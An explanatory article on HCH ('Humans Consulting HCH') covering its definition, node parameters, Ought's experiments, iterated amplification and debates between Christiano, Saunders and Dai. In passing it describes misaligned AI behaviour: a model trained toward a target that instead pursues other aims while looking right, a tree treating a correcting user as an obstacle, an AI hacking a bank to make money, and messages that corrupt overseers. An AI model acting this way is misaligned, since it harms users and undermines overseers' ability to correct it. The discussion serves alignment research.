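# Humans Consulting HCH (HCH): its parameters, the definition of a node, and the weak and strong versions

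## What is HCH, and what was it proposed for?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process for answering questions. A person answers a question with the help of perfect copies of himself, and each copy can consult further copies in the same way. Nobody can run it, since it needs an unlimited number of exact copies of one person. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because it describes the goal of one family of training methods.

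Paul Christiano, a researcher in that field, introduced HCH on 29 January 2016 in a post of about a page, *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he republished on the forum LessWrong in 2018. He asks the reader to imagine a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. When Hugh asks it a question, it returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. The machine therefore imitates a Hugh who has the machine himself, and that machine imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on. The name is recursive in the same way, because the "HCH" at the end of it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

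Suppose someone asks Hugh which of two used cars a family should buy. The top of the process might look like this:

- Which of these two cars should the family buy?
  - Which car will cost less over five years?
    - How much will each car use in fuel, at 12,000 kilometres a year?
    - What repairs do cars of each model and age usually need?
  - Which car is safer?
    - How did each model do in crash tests?
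    - Which safety features does each car lack?

The Hugh at the top writes two questions, gets two answers at once, and weighs cost against safety. He never looks at a crash test, and the copy who deals with crash tests doesn't know that anyone is worried about money. Any copy at the bottom can answer from what he knows or ask further questions.

Writers on HCH describe this using computer science terms for trees. Each copy of Hugh, together with the question he received, is a *node*, and the node at the top is the *root*. When a node asks a new copy a question, that question is a *subquery*, the asking node is the *parent*, and the answering node is its *child*. A node's *depth* is the number of steps down to it from the root, so the crash-test copy is at depth 2. The *branching factor* is the number of subqueries that each node asks, which is two here. If every node asks *b* subqueries,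 there are *b*^*d* nodes at depth *d*, a number that grows very quickly with depth.

### A stand-in for enlightened judgment

Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify precisely what he called "a human's enlightened judgment". A machine built to serve a person needs a target to aim at. The person's offhand answers make a poor target, because people are often in a hurry or miss something. What the person would say after unlimited reflection seems better, but that description doesn't tell an engineer what to compute. HCH replaces the unlimited reflection with a procedure in which every step is an ordinary person doing a limited amount of thinking. Christiano wrote that the idea had "plenty of problems" but that he knew of nothing better.

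HCH grew out of an earlier text by Christiano about "considered judgment", which survives on the wiki Arbital as *Implementing our considered judgment*. There he supposes that he has a very powerful prediction algorithm and asks how he could use it to build a machine that does what he wants. If he had a function *J* that returned the right answer to any question, the machine could compute *J*("What should the machine do?") and do it. To define "right", he imagines spending a few days on a question *Q* with all his normal tools, including programming, experiments and conversations with friends, plus an oracle. He can ask the oracle any other question, and it immediately returns his considered judgment on that question, meaning whatever he would have written after going through the same process for it.

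Write *R*^*J*(*Q*) for the answer he produces when the oracle behaves like the function *J*. Then *J* reflects his considered judgment if

*J*(*Q*) = *R*^*J*(*Q*) for every question *Q*.

In words, he has consulted the oracle as much as he likes and still ends up agreeing with it. Mathematicians call such a *J* a fixed point, and Christiano calls the condition a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists if *J* may choose among answers at random, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one.

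Chess shows why the oracle helps. Suppose Christiano is asked whether White can win from some position. He asks the oracle whether White wins from each position that White's legal moves lead to, and he answers yes if the oracle says yes for any of them. If the position is already checkmate, he can answer without the oracle. Correct answers near the end of the game therefore produce correct answers one move earlier, and so on back to the opening, although nobody looks more than one move ahead.

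Most questions are harder to split into parts. How long a flight will take depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on the psychology of each member. For even harder questions to split, such as how best to get to the moon, Christiano suggests asking the oracle which method to use, or dividing all possible proposals into two groups, asking for the best in each and comparing the two. He can also ask before each step whether that step is likely to introduce an error.

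Christiano also gives reasons for doubt. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't think to ask "How should I approach this question?" Christiano suspects that adults with a few days to think are past some threshold that she is below. Much of the case for HCH depends on this intuition. If no such threshold exists, a wiser being might view an adult's considered judgment much as the adult views the child's, though Christiano adds that the adult's considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than what the adult thinks now.

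HCH is also limited by the evidence available to it. A person can't work out how much Mars weighs by consulting copies of himself unless he already has the evidence or can collect it within his few days. Christiano regards this as harmless, since the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment.

### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

HCH is only worth aiming at if people can solve hard problems in small pieces. *Factored cognition* means splitting a problem into small tasks for separate workers, who see little of the whole. Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can look things up and do some sums, but she can't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose she gets 100 assistants, who are sped-up copies of her. Each has 15 minutes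 to think, but she receives their answers instantly. If each assistant also gets 100 assistants, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought. One more level brings the total to nearly 29 years, all within her 15 minutes. Whether 29 years of thought divided this way is worth anything like 29 years of one person's thinking is a separate question. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought works through the multiplication 351 × 5019, in which a worker can hand 300 × 5019 to someone else. Ought caps the total number of calls to the human worker because it wants systems that can run, and HCH is the limiting case with no cap.

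*Iterated amplification* is a training method that uses the same idea. Machine-learning systems often learn from people who demonstrate a task or grade attempts at it, but for some tasks, such as designing a transit system, no person can do either. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method for such tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They pair a human, *H*, with several copies of the model in training, *X*. Given a question, *H* writes a subquestion, reads the answer from *X*, writes another, and after a fixed number of rounds gives a final answer. *X* then learns to produce that final answer directly. At the start *X* answers at random, so *H* gets no help and *X* learns only what *H* can do alone. Once *X* can give those simple answers, *H* can combine them to answer slightly harder questions, *X* learns these too, and the cycle repeats.

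For a question about two transit designs, *H* might ask *X* to compare their usefulness and costs and to look for risks, and then decide how much each consideration should count. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A human can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest tasks in the hierarchy are ones like judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If all goes well, as Christiano and colleagues put it, the trained model approximates the behaviour of "an exponentially large team of copies of *H*". Their experiments used only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program played the part of *H*. *X* learned the problems almost as fast as a model that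 trained on the correct answers. The results show that the training loop can work, but not whether people can divide up real problems.

### Why describe something nobody can run?

The connection with HCH is easiest to see in the simplest version of the method, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls imitative amplification. A model *M* learns to imitate a human who has access to *M*. If the imitation were perfect, the model would answer every question as the human would when consulting that same model, which is the definition of Hugh's machine. Perfect imitation would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

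Describing the endpoint is still useful because it lets researchers split a hard problem in two. The first question is whether the answers would be safe and helpful if training hit its target, HCH, exactly. Researchers can study this without training anything. The second is a machine learning question: whether a real training run comes close to the target or instead produces a model that has other aims and merely looks right. A flaw in the target is serious because better engineering won't remove it. Hubinger gives the example of intuitive insight. If hard problems call for sudden flashes of it and a tree of humans can't reproduce them, a model that converges on HCH won't solve those problems either. He is hopeful about safety, with reservations. HCH consists entirely of humans, and the designers have some control over what those humans do, but the humans could still follow a harmful policy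 by accident or on purpose.

HCH is a target for the model's answers and doesn't constrain how the model reaches them, so we shouldn't expect to find copies of *H* inside the model. Christiano and colleagues point out that training discards the hierarchy, and that the trained model may solve as a whole a problem that *H* could only handle in parts.

Researchers still list iterated amplification as a method for scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes iterated amplification alongside debate and AI critics, but objects that all these methods "bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". This objection applies especially to HCH, because the same human is at every node.

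### Three ways of reading HCH

People who argue about HCH often misunderstand one another because they take it to be different kinds of thing. To clear this up, Adam Shimi separates three interpretations and argues that each has its own standard of success.

HCH can be a *philosophical abstraction*, a clean version of the vague idea of enlightened judgment. The test is whether it is simple and agrees with firm intuitions, for example that enlightened judgment takes many perspectives into account and doesn't change without new information. Shimi illustrates the test with an argument Joe Collman made about debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Applied to HCH, the argument is that a sufficiently altruistic Hugh, asked something trivial, might decide that the world would gain more from a cancer treatment and return that instead. The reply would be valuable,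 but most people expect enlightened judgment on a question to answer it. If the argument works, it counts against HCH as an abstraction, and a more virtuous Hugh makes the problem worse.

HCH can be read as an *intermediary alignment scheme*, somewhere between a pure ideal and a method that engineers could carry out. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which identifies a person's real wishes with the ones they would have after learning every relevant fact, weighing every option at leisure and seeing through their own biases. That definition doesn't indicate how to build anything. HCH at least has a structure that a system can approximate, which raises the practical questions of how closely a real system can do so and with what trade-offs. Shimi places Ought's experiments under this reading, including one in which participants evaluated arguments about film reviews one step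 at a time. The experiments investigate what HCH can do on the assumption that it is safe, so they shouldn't be faulted for failing to show its safety.

The remaining reading treats HCH as a *model of computation*, like the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Theorists replace Hugh with something they can define, such as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm (one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), and ask which problems a tree of these can solve. This lets them prove theorems, but the model no longer includes a human. No one has a formal definition of a "reasonable" or "cooperative" person, and Shimi thinks writing one might be as hard as formalising good judgment itself. A proof about trees of algorithms therefore applies to Hugh only to the extent that Hugh can and will behave like the algorithm.

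### What the 2016 text leaves open

Christiano wrote that HCH "is easy to specify very precisely". That is fair for the recursion, but his post leaves nearly everything else unspecified, including how long Hugh has, whether he sits in an empty room or a library, how long a question or answer can be, and whether he can go back to a copy and ask what the copy meant. The older account of considered judgment was more definite in some ways. It specified a few days of work and stored questions and answers as files of at most one gigabyte. The wording of the definition also varies. In the LessWrong text the machine imitates how Hugh would *answer*, while in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* it imitates what the human would *do* if someone asked her the question.

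Because of these gaps, the definition covers both a Hugh with five minutes and one-line messages and a Hugh with a week, a laptop and book-length messages. There is little reason to expect the two to agree on a hard question. Christiano later described a "strong" version in which copies can keep talking to one another, and the original is now known as weak HCH. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Rafael Harth concluded that HCH is a family of schemes that differ in the human and in how long he gets to think. He later added that they also differ in the channel through which the copies communicate.

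## How is a single node defined?

Harth went on to write a definition with all three of these choices built into it. He treats HCH as a class of schemes, {HCH_{h,t,ℓ}}, with one member for each way of fixing the parameters. The parameter *h* stands for the human and his surroundings, *t* is a positive number that sets a time limit, and *ℓ* describes the communication channel, meaning what kind of message a copy may send and how long it can be. With those fixed, a node works like this:

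1. A node is a human in the setting that *h* describes, and he starts with one question, *q*.
2. He exists for time *t*.
3. During that time he can start another node with a question *q*′ of his own, as often as he likes, and he gets that node's output immediately.
4. By the end of time *t* he has to give an output that meets the conditions in *ℓ*.

The nodes that the human *h* starts are the same type of object as he is. The whole scheme is a single node, started with the question the user wants answered. Harth calls this definition semi-formal, and it could hardly be fully formal as long as *h* is a person in a room.

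Under clause 1, Hugh has only the question, his general knowledge, and whatever *h* includes in the room. He has no memory of earlier questions.

Clause 3 lets Hugh ask "as often as he likes", but the time he needs to write each question and read each reply limits how many he can ask. If a question and its reply together take him 30 seconds, he can make at most 30 subqueries in 15 minutes. There is no limit on the depth of the tree of permitted calls, because a child is the same type of node as his parent. He gets the full time *t*, not what remains of his parent's, and has the same right to ask.

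In Ought's capped schemes, by contrast, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a subquery may use. When the answer comes back, the system deducts only what the subquery used. A worker with two calls left is in a different position from one with two million, so these workers aren't all nodes of the same type.

Harth's earlier version, HCH_{h,t}, didn't specify the communication channel. Two people could agree on Hugh as the human and an hour as the time limit, yet one could mean a scheme in which copies exchange single sentences and the other a scheme in which they exchange spreadsheets. The third parameter, *ℓ*, removes that ambiguity by specifying the channel. Clause 4 applies *ℓ* only to outputs, but Harth describes it as the communication channel in general, so it makes sense to apply it to questions too.

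### The definition as a program and as an equation

In pseudocode, with *h*, *t* and *ℓ* fixed beforehand, the definition looks like this:

```
function HCH(q):
    start a fresh copy of h in his setting and show him q
    start his clock
    until he gives an output or his clock reaches t:
        if he asks a question q′ that ℓ allows:
            stop his clock
            a′ = HCH(q′)
            show him a′
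            restart his clock
    return his output, which must meet the conditions of ℓ
```

The function calls itself in the middle, and everything else is one man at a desk. The same thing as an equation is

HCH_{h,t,ℓ}(*q*) = *h*_{t,ℓ}(*q*, HCH_{h,t,ℓ}) for every question *q*.

The answer to *q* is what *h* says about *q*, within time *t* and in a form *ℓ* allows, when he can call the same function on any question. Christiano's condition for considered judgment has the same structure, with a few days of work and one-gigabyte files as one choice of *t* and *ℓ*. The program and the equation agree as long as every chain of subqueries ends.

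Ought's *Recursive amplification* contains working code of nearly this shape, with a language model in place of the human. The program prompts the model for subquestions, calls itself on each one, and then has the model answer the original question with the subquestions and their answers in the prompt as background. It also has a depth counter, which HCH lacks. At depth 0 the model answers without help, and at every other depth it must produce subquestions even if it doesn't need them. Hugh can decide whether a question needs splitting, and Ought leaves it as an exercise for the reader to give the model the same choice.

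### Working through 351 × 5019

Ought's multiplication example is small enough to follow all the way through. Hugh, at the root, receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" He notices that 351 is 300 + 50 + 1, so he can multiply 5019 by each of these numbers and add the results. He asks for 300 × 5019 first. Suppose the copy who gets this question would rather ask for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros, and the other copies work alone. Then five nodes take part:

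| Node | Question he receives | Answers he gets from his children | His output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 351 × 5019 | 1,505,700, then 250,950, then 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| First child | 300 × 5019 | 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
| Second child | 50 × 5019 | none | 250,950 |
| Third child | 1 × 5019 | none | 5,019 |
| Child of the first child | 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 |

By the end, Hugh, at the root, has his question, three subqueries with their answers, and his own thinking, which here consists of splitting 351 and doing the final addition. Harth calls the question-and-answer pairs and this thinking together an *explanation* of the answer. Hugh has to be satisfied that the explanation implies the answer, or he risks returning something false.

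The copy who multiplies by 300 never sees the number 351. He doesn't know that anyone will add his result to other numbers, or that two other copies are working on the same problem. The root doesn't see 15,057 or find out that his first child asked for help. If the copy at the bottom swapped two digits and returned 15,075, the root would receive 1,507,500 and return 1,763,469, and nothing in front of him would show where the mistake came from.

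Hugh can partly protect himself against mistakes, because he reads each answer before he writes the next question. After the first answer he could ask, "Is 1,505,700 divided by 300 equal to 5019?" He could also give the final addition to a new copy. He couldn't have written either question at the start, since both contain numbers that other copies had to find first. In Ought's code, the model initially writes all its subquestions together and the program answers them in parallel. This is faster, but no question can build on an earlier answer. Ought's *Amplification Revisited* switches to asking one at a time for this reason. In HCH itself, asking in parallel wouldn't be faster for Hugh, because he never waits for answers.

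In a talk about its experiments in 2018, Ought gave a reason for keeping the copies so ignorant of one another: it wants a record of reasoning that a machine could learn from. If a different person handles each question, and nobody has more than 15 minutes, no understanding can build up unseen in one person's head. Anything one part of the work needs from another has to be in the written questions and answers.

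The same talk describes arithmetic as perhaps the easiest case that isn't trivial. Everyone who learned multiplication at school knows a rule for splitting a problem into parts whose answers combine exactly. The example shows how nodes work, but it is weak evidence that they could handle a question for which nobody has such a rule. Even multiplication becomes awkward when the numbers are too long to fit in a message, because workers then need pointers, which are short references to data stored elsewhere.

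### Why answers have to arrive instantly

Suppose that *t* is 15 minutes and that a reply takes as long as the thinking behind it. The root reads his question for a minute and then starts a child. The child is the same type of node, so he also has 15 minutes, but if he uses all of them, his answer arrives a minute after the root's deadline. He has to finish early to be useful, and his own children have to finish even earlier. If every node needs one minute before he asks and one minute after he gets the reply, a chain can't contain more than seven nodes. Any number of copies could work side by side, but they would all have to finish within the root's 15 minutes, which, as Ought points out, would defeat the purpose of asking.

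In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Harth avoids the problem by freezing time for a node whenever she asks a subtree a question and restarting it when the subtree answers. To her, the answer seems to arrive instantly. The limit *t* therefore applies only to a node's own thinking. If the root of the multiplication tree thinks for three minutes and the other four copies think for one minute each, the total thinking time is seven minutes, but only three minutes pass for the root.

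Richard Kennaway, commenting under Christiano's post, couldn't see what Hugh would gain from the machine unless it simulated him faster than he could think. Even then, he expected Hugh only to get the same answer he would have reached alone, sooner. The frozen clock resolves the first objection, since the machine takes no time for Hugh, but it doesn't address the second, which is about how divided thinking compares with one person's thinking.

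### Imitating a frozen clock with real people

A real person can't be held in a fixed state, so experiments with people need a substitute. Ought considers three.

The simplest option is to pause Hugh's timer while he waits for answers, but he keeps thinking during the pause. If each of the root's three children takes ten minutes, Hugh at the root gets half an hour to think about the problem on top of his official 15 minutes. An experiment like this can't show what people achieve with 15 minutes each, because some of them had far more time to think.

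Alternatively, Hugh could write a small program that combines the answers. In the multiplication example, he would write "add the three results" and leave, and a computer would do the addition. He gets no extra thinking time because he never comes back. But this works only if he knows beforehand what to do with the answers. When choosing a car, he can't write "weigh cost against safety" as a simple program, and he can't ask a further question when a reply surprises him.

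Ought prefers to pause the timer and change the worker. One person works until they ask the first subquery, a new person reads the answer and works until the next subquery, and so on. Nobody gets extra time, but anything the first person understood and didn't write down is lost. Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. For 351 × 5019, the note "351 = 300 + 50 + 1, add the three products" would be enough.

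Using a new worker at every step changes what a node is. Harth's node is one person, who still remembers why he asked the first question when the third answer arrives. With a new worker at each step, anything the next worker needs to remember has to be on the page. Ought therefore models the human as a rule without memory that takes the current page and gives the next action. If that action is to ask something, the system produces two new pages: the old page with a reference to the subquery added, and a page for the child with only the question on it. Repeating this step grows the tree.

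An experiment from autumn 2018 gives some idea of how much changing workers partway through a problem hinders progress. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers volunteered to work in ten-minute turns on problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player was new to the problem and inherited the previous players' notes and program. They started 40 problems and solved four, working 48 hours in total.

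One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug lasted until the final player because finding it in ten minutes required understanding a large program first. The work went better when someone had left a small, self-contained task. On a problem about primes, for example, the player could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest.

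The four solved problems support only a limited conclusion. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. They ran no careful comparison with people working alone, and the players had little practice, so they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay. Relay players also lose time picking up half-finished problems. This is a limitation of the relay as a substitute for HCH, where Hugh comes out of the freeze with his memory intact. But a child in HCH starts with no memory of the earlier work, just as a relay player does, so the lesson about leaving tasks that make sense by themselves still applies.

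### What the definition leaves open

Kennaway also asked whether a Hugh far down the tree knows how far down he is. The four clauses don't include this information. Every node has the same setting and a question, so even the root can't be sure that his reply will go to the user and not to another Hugh. Another commenter under Christiano's post, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh could pass along a number for how finely he and his copies have already divided the problem, or the full list of questions above the present one. With the list, a copy could notice that A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Passing this information takes up room in the channel and requires a convention that Hugh would have to settle on before anyone copied him. Ought's program keeps its depth counter out of the prompt, so the model isn't given its depth either, but the program doesn't let it ask subquestions once the counter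 reaches zero.

The definition also doesn't specify whether Hugh's behaviour is random. The equation makes *h* look like an ordinary function, with one output for each input. Real people vary, although perfect copies who start in the same state might not. This affects how Hugh can check an answer. If his behaviour is fixed, asking the same question twice gets the same reply, including any mistake, so he has to rephrase the question. If it varies between copies, he can ask five times and take the most common answer, but HCH(*q*) is then a probability distribution over answers, and both sides of the equation must give the same distribution. Ought planned to save labour by storing each worker's action and reusing it whenever the same page came up again, which in effect treats the behaviour as fixed.

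Finally, clause 4 requires Hugh to give an output by time *t*, but there is no rule for what happens if he misses the deadline. His parent could receive a blank page, or whatever Hugh had written by then. If the parent receives nothing at all, his clock never restarts, and neither does that of anyone above him, so one slow copy can stop the whole tree. An output that breaks the conditions of *ℓ*, such as by being too long, raises the same problem. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could report that he didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem. That is a valid output under clause 4, and his parent can then try to split the question another way.

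## What do the human, the time limit and the channel each change?

Suppose every copy of Hugh has 15 minutes and may write one page per message, and only *h* changes. In an empty room, Hugh has to split 351 × 5019 into easier products. With a calculator, he gets the answer without asking anyone. He can look up how a car did in crash tests if the room has a library, but otherwise he and all his copies have to rely on memory. The parameter *h* therefore has to specify the room and the tools as well as the person.

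Arbital's account of considered judgment holds all of this constant, so the same two days repeat and only the question and the oracle's replies change. Ought limits contact with the outside world. Workers can search Wikipedia, since its articles change slowly compared with the time it takes to solve a problem. They can't all talk to the user, because each message changes the conversation for everyone else.

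### Why instructions matter

*h* also includes what Hugh has learned about his job. William Saunders, who has written several analyses of Christiano's proposals, thinks people often picture the wrong kind of worker. They imagine Bob, who does small jobs on Amazon's online piecework marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Bob gets a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly, and either answers or asks other workers. The argument for trusting a tree of Bobs is that each Bob means well, thinks as humans do, and writes messages other people can check.

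Saunders contrasts this with a lookup table. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who write down 100 million queries that, they claim, capture all human reasoning. For each query they add the subquestions to ask and some simple code to combine the answers. The "human" at each node is then just a call to the table. In a third version, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely. Bob studies it, and the team runs experiments with people like him until it knows what they will do. Saunders compares this Bob to a translator, who can learn to put any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could write out all the translations in advance.

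Saunders doubts that good intentions alone would keep a large tree safe, because untrained workers might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. Christiano gives an example of the accidental case in *Universality and security amplification*. A node asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Although both questions look harmless, the tree is now pursuing an imperfect description of the user as if it were exact, and a user who tried to correct it would be an obstacle to this. Christiano would call this incorrigible, because a *corrigible* assistant, roughly, tries to help the user and keeps the user in control.

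His advice is to ask what to do *given that* the description is only a best guess at the user's values, because that leaves a reason to go back and check. Christiano accepts that Hugh would need to understand this problem beforehand and that "being sensible" isn't enough.

Even well-meaning workers can lose track of the purpose of their work. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, gives the example of a group that wants to increase YouTube's revenue and decides to aim for more views. Another group, given that subgoal without the reason for it, meets it by counting every view three times. Training could help in HCH because every node is the same person. If Hugh learns to state the purpose of each subquery, and to ask what a number is for before he tries to raise it, all his copies will have the same habits, whereas a crowd of strangers would have to be taught them.

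A commenter objected that the table and the manual give up part of what made the approach attractive. People had hoped that copying the way humans reason would spare researchers from having to find and solve every problem of reasoning in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that Bob can still notice a typo and answer the question the writer meant, and that a table can include misspelled questions and a thousand extra sanity checks. The team still needs some process that would correct every way the reasoning could go wrong, and relying more on the manual for safety makes the safety of HCH depend less on Bob's being human.

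### A threshold for the person

Some choices of *h* might gain very little from the tree. In Christiano's example on Arbital, a four-year-old would play terrible chess even with the oracle's help, while an adult would probably play perfectly.

Zhu reports that Christiano thinks most humans above some level of intelligence are *universal reasoners*, who could work out arbitrarily complex things given enough time to reflect, and that he doesn't think chimpanzees are. To make this plausible, Zhu imagines someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic and wants to prove Fermat's last theorem. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each step down, from 180 to 160 to 140 to 120, multiplies the time by 100. The person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two billion, years.

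This shows how large the exchange rate between time and talent could be without making the task impossible, but it isn't evidence that the rate is finite. If the person at 120 could never have some idea that comes easily to the person at 140, the chain breaks at that step, no matter how many years are added. Zhu's argument is also about one person reflecting for a very long time, so it applies to HCH only if copies with short lives can do the same work.

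Christiano also suggests how a threshold could arise. Hugh can ask a copy to check an answer, but the copy makes mistakes too. If a round of checking removes more errors than it adds, Hugh can repeat it until few errors are left. If it adds more than it removes, further checking makes the answer worse. Two people who differ only a little in how carefully they check could therefore end up with trees of very different quality.

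### What fits into the time limit

The time limit *t* can change while Hugh and his room stay the same. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes. Harth uses an hour as his example, and says it is unclear whether any human could produce superintelligent answers with an hour per node. Considered judgment allows a few days, and two full days is 192 times Ought's limit. A result or intuition about one of these schemes may therefore not apply to another.

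In the comments under Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what the hardest problem is that a tree could solve with one day per person, ten queries each, and ten levels. Christiano answered that it depends on the human, but that the tree might be able to go from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. If the root counts as the first level, the tree has about 1.1 billion nodes and three million years of total working time, but the difficulty, as cousin_it replied, is that one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for someone at each level of the tree, but got no answer in that thread.

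A node can't keep what he learns. If Hugh spends his day on the first chapters of a calculus textbook, he can pass on only what he writes in his output. The next Hugh, like the relay players, has to spend part of his own time reading it. Zhu thinks it would be difficult for weak HCH to work out how to build a rocket if the human didn't know calculus. He is more hopeful about strong HCH, where the copies could store what they learn in a shared memory.

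With a few days, Hugh can run a small experiment or learn the basics of a subject. With 15 minutes, he can read a few pages, ask some questions and combine the answers, but any subject he doesn't already know has to reach him in pieces he can use without understanding the whole. With a few seconds, he can't even process the answers, and Christiano says his own judgment wouldn't be reasonable under that limit. So the same person could be above the reasoning threshold when *t* is a day and below it when *t* is a minute.

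### Wide and narrow channels

The channel *ℓ* might carry only one short sentence or, as in the account of considered judgment, a gigabyte file. Such a file could hold a whole library, although Hugh could read only a small part of it. Even a moderate limit rules out some simple jobs. In Ought's example, workers can't sort a list of a million items if the list doesn't fit into a message and they have no pointers.

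*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of *overseer*. The overseer is the human whom the training method amplifies, and corresponds to a node in HCH. A *high-bandwidth* overseer accepts any request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. He can read as much of the input as he has time for, and he sees the results of the tasks he delegates. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may only look at inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the replies he gets. He has to pass on anything larger without reading it.

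These finite sets are small. Christiano feels "pretty safe" in assuming that 10^8 queries contain nothing that would corrupt a careful overseer, and "pretty unsafe" at 10^30. Saunders converts the two numbers into amounts of material:

| Kind of input | About 10^8 possibilities | About 10^30 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
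| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

More words fit through the channel if they are typical English, because each word makes the next one easier to guess. "What is 300 × 5019?" is about the right size for the narrow channel. A question that included the service history of two used cars would be far too long.

If a narrow channel lets Hugh see only 100 million different inputs, someone could record his response to each one and replace him with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth humans could.

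### Why anyone would want short messages

The limit is this severe for security reasons. Christiano calls a sequence of messages an *attack* if it makes a person stop cooperating, as a very persuasive argument for sabotage might. If Hugh feels a random urge to do harm on one day in a million, a group of copies can outvote the one who has it. But an argument that corrupts Hugh corrupts every copy who reads it, and a corrupted copy can put the same argument into his own messages.

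Christiano hopes to split questions until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. To define "simple", he imagines a person making up queries at random by all sorts of methods. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that the person produces query *Q*, then the complexity of *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

The more often people would come up with a question, the lower its complexity. Let *k*_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let *k*_0 be the level at which questions become too simple to split further. If *k*_A is greater than *k*_0, the tree can break a complex question into pieces below *k*_A, so no node has to look at anything dangerous.

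This requires subqueries to be simpler than the questions they come from. For example, "When did this event happen?" could help answer whether the event contributed to the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Because it serves many larger questions, it comes up more often than any one of them, so it counts as simpler. In Christiano's model, the person produces half of his random queries by choosing a larger question and then picking one of its *N* subqueries. A subquery is sure to be simpler than its parent if nobody could guess the parent from it with a probability above 1/(2*N*). For *N* = 16 that is 1 in 32, so the subquery must leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity, but this one shows a tradeoff, because the information a subquery leaves out for safety is context that the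 child may need.

His figure of 10^8 comes from an estimate of how many queries people could test. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would make their two million queries worth between 20 million and two billion random ones. No one has run this search, and the safe limit is still based on Christiano's intuition about a careful, well-briefed person.

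### What short messages leave out

People can do many things that they can't explain. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, uses translation as an example. A bilingual person may be able to use what she knows about French only by reading a whole sentence and noticing how she would put it in English. If each node sees only two words, nobody uses that knowledge. Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to split the task. He expects the translation to get worse, possibly until the tree contains no knowledge of French and can only recommend a dictionary. He calls a person restricted in this way an "impoverished overseer".

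In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai (2018) argues that the same loss would affect the abilities that are supposed to make the system safe. Understanding a request and being helpful require a sense of what people usually mean and what this user would mind, and much of that is tacit. An overseer who sees only fragments would read requests too literally and often miss their ambiguity. Dai imagines asking an AI to make some money and finding that it has hacked a bank, because it didn't know that the user would object.

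Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and would be incorrigible only if the AI hid the theft to avoid correction. He expects a capable system to avoid such an obvious mistake anyway. His answer doesn't restore the missing knowledge. For that, he suggests letting the tree learn from outside sources, such as human translators. Dai objects that the original problem then returns. If the system learns from people in large chunks, it may corrupt them and learn from the corrupted versions. If it learns in small chunks, it misses their tacit knowledge.

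Dai also asks why the scheme would still need humans. If researchers have to train people to process tiny inputs by explicit rules, those people are "human transistors", and a programmer could write the rules directly. Christiano gives two reasons to keep the scheme. The more important one, in his view, is that the rules might describe a method that works but is far too slow to run, and iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. The other is that a person who responds to small inputs still gives the system much more expressive power than hand-written code would. But the first reason supports the training method more than it supports having a person at the nodes, and Dai points out that an algorithm could take the human's place there.

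Christiano hopes for a small *core* of reasoning that avoids incorrigible behaviour and gets better at understanding users as the tree grows, though he doesn't expect it to understand them well from the start. He called Dai's argument "reasonable but not decisive", which seems fair, since nobody had shown that such a core exists or that it can't exist.

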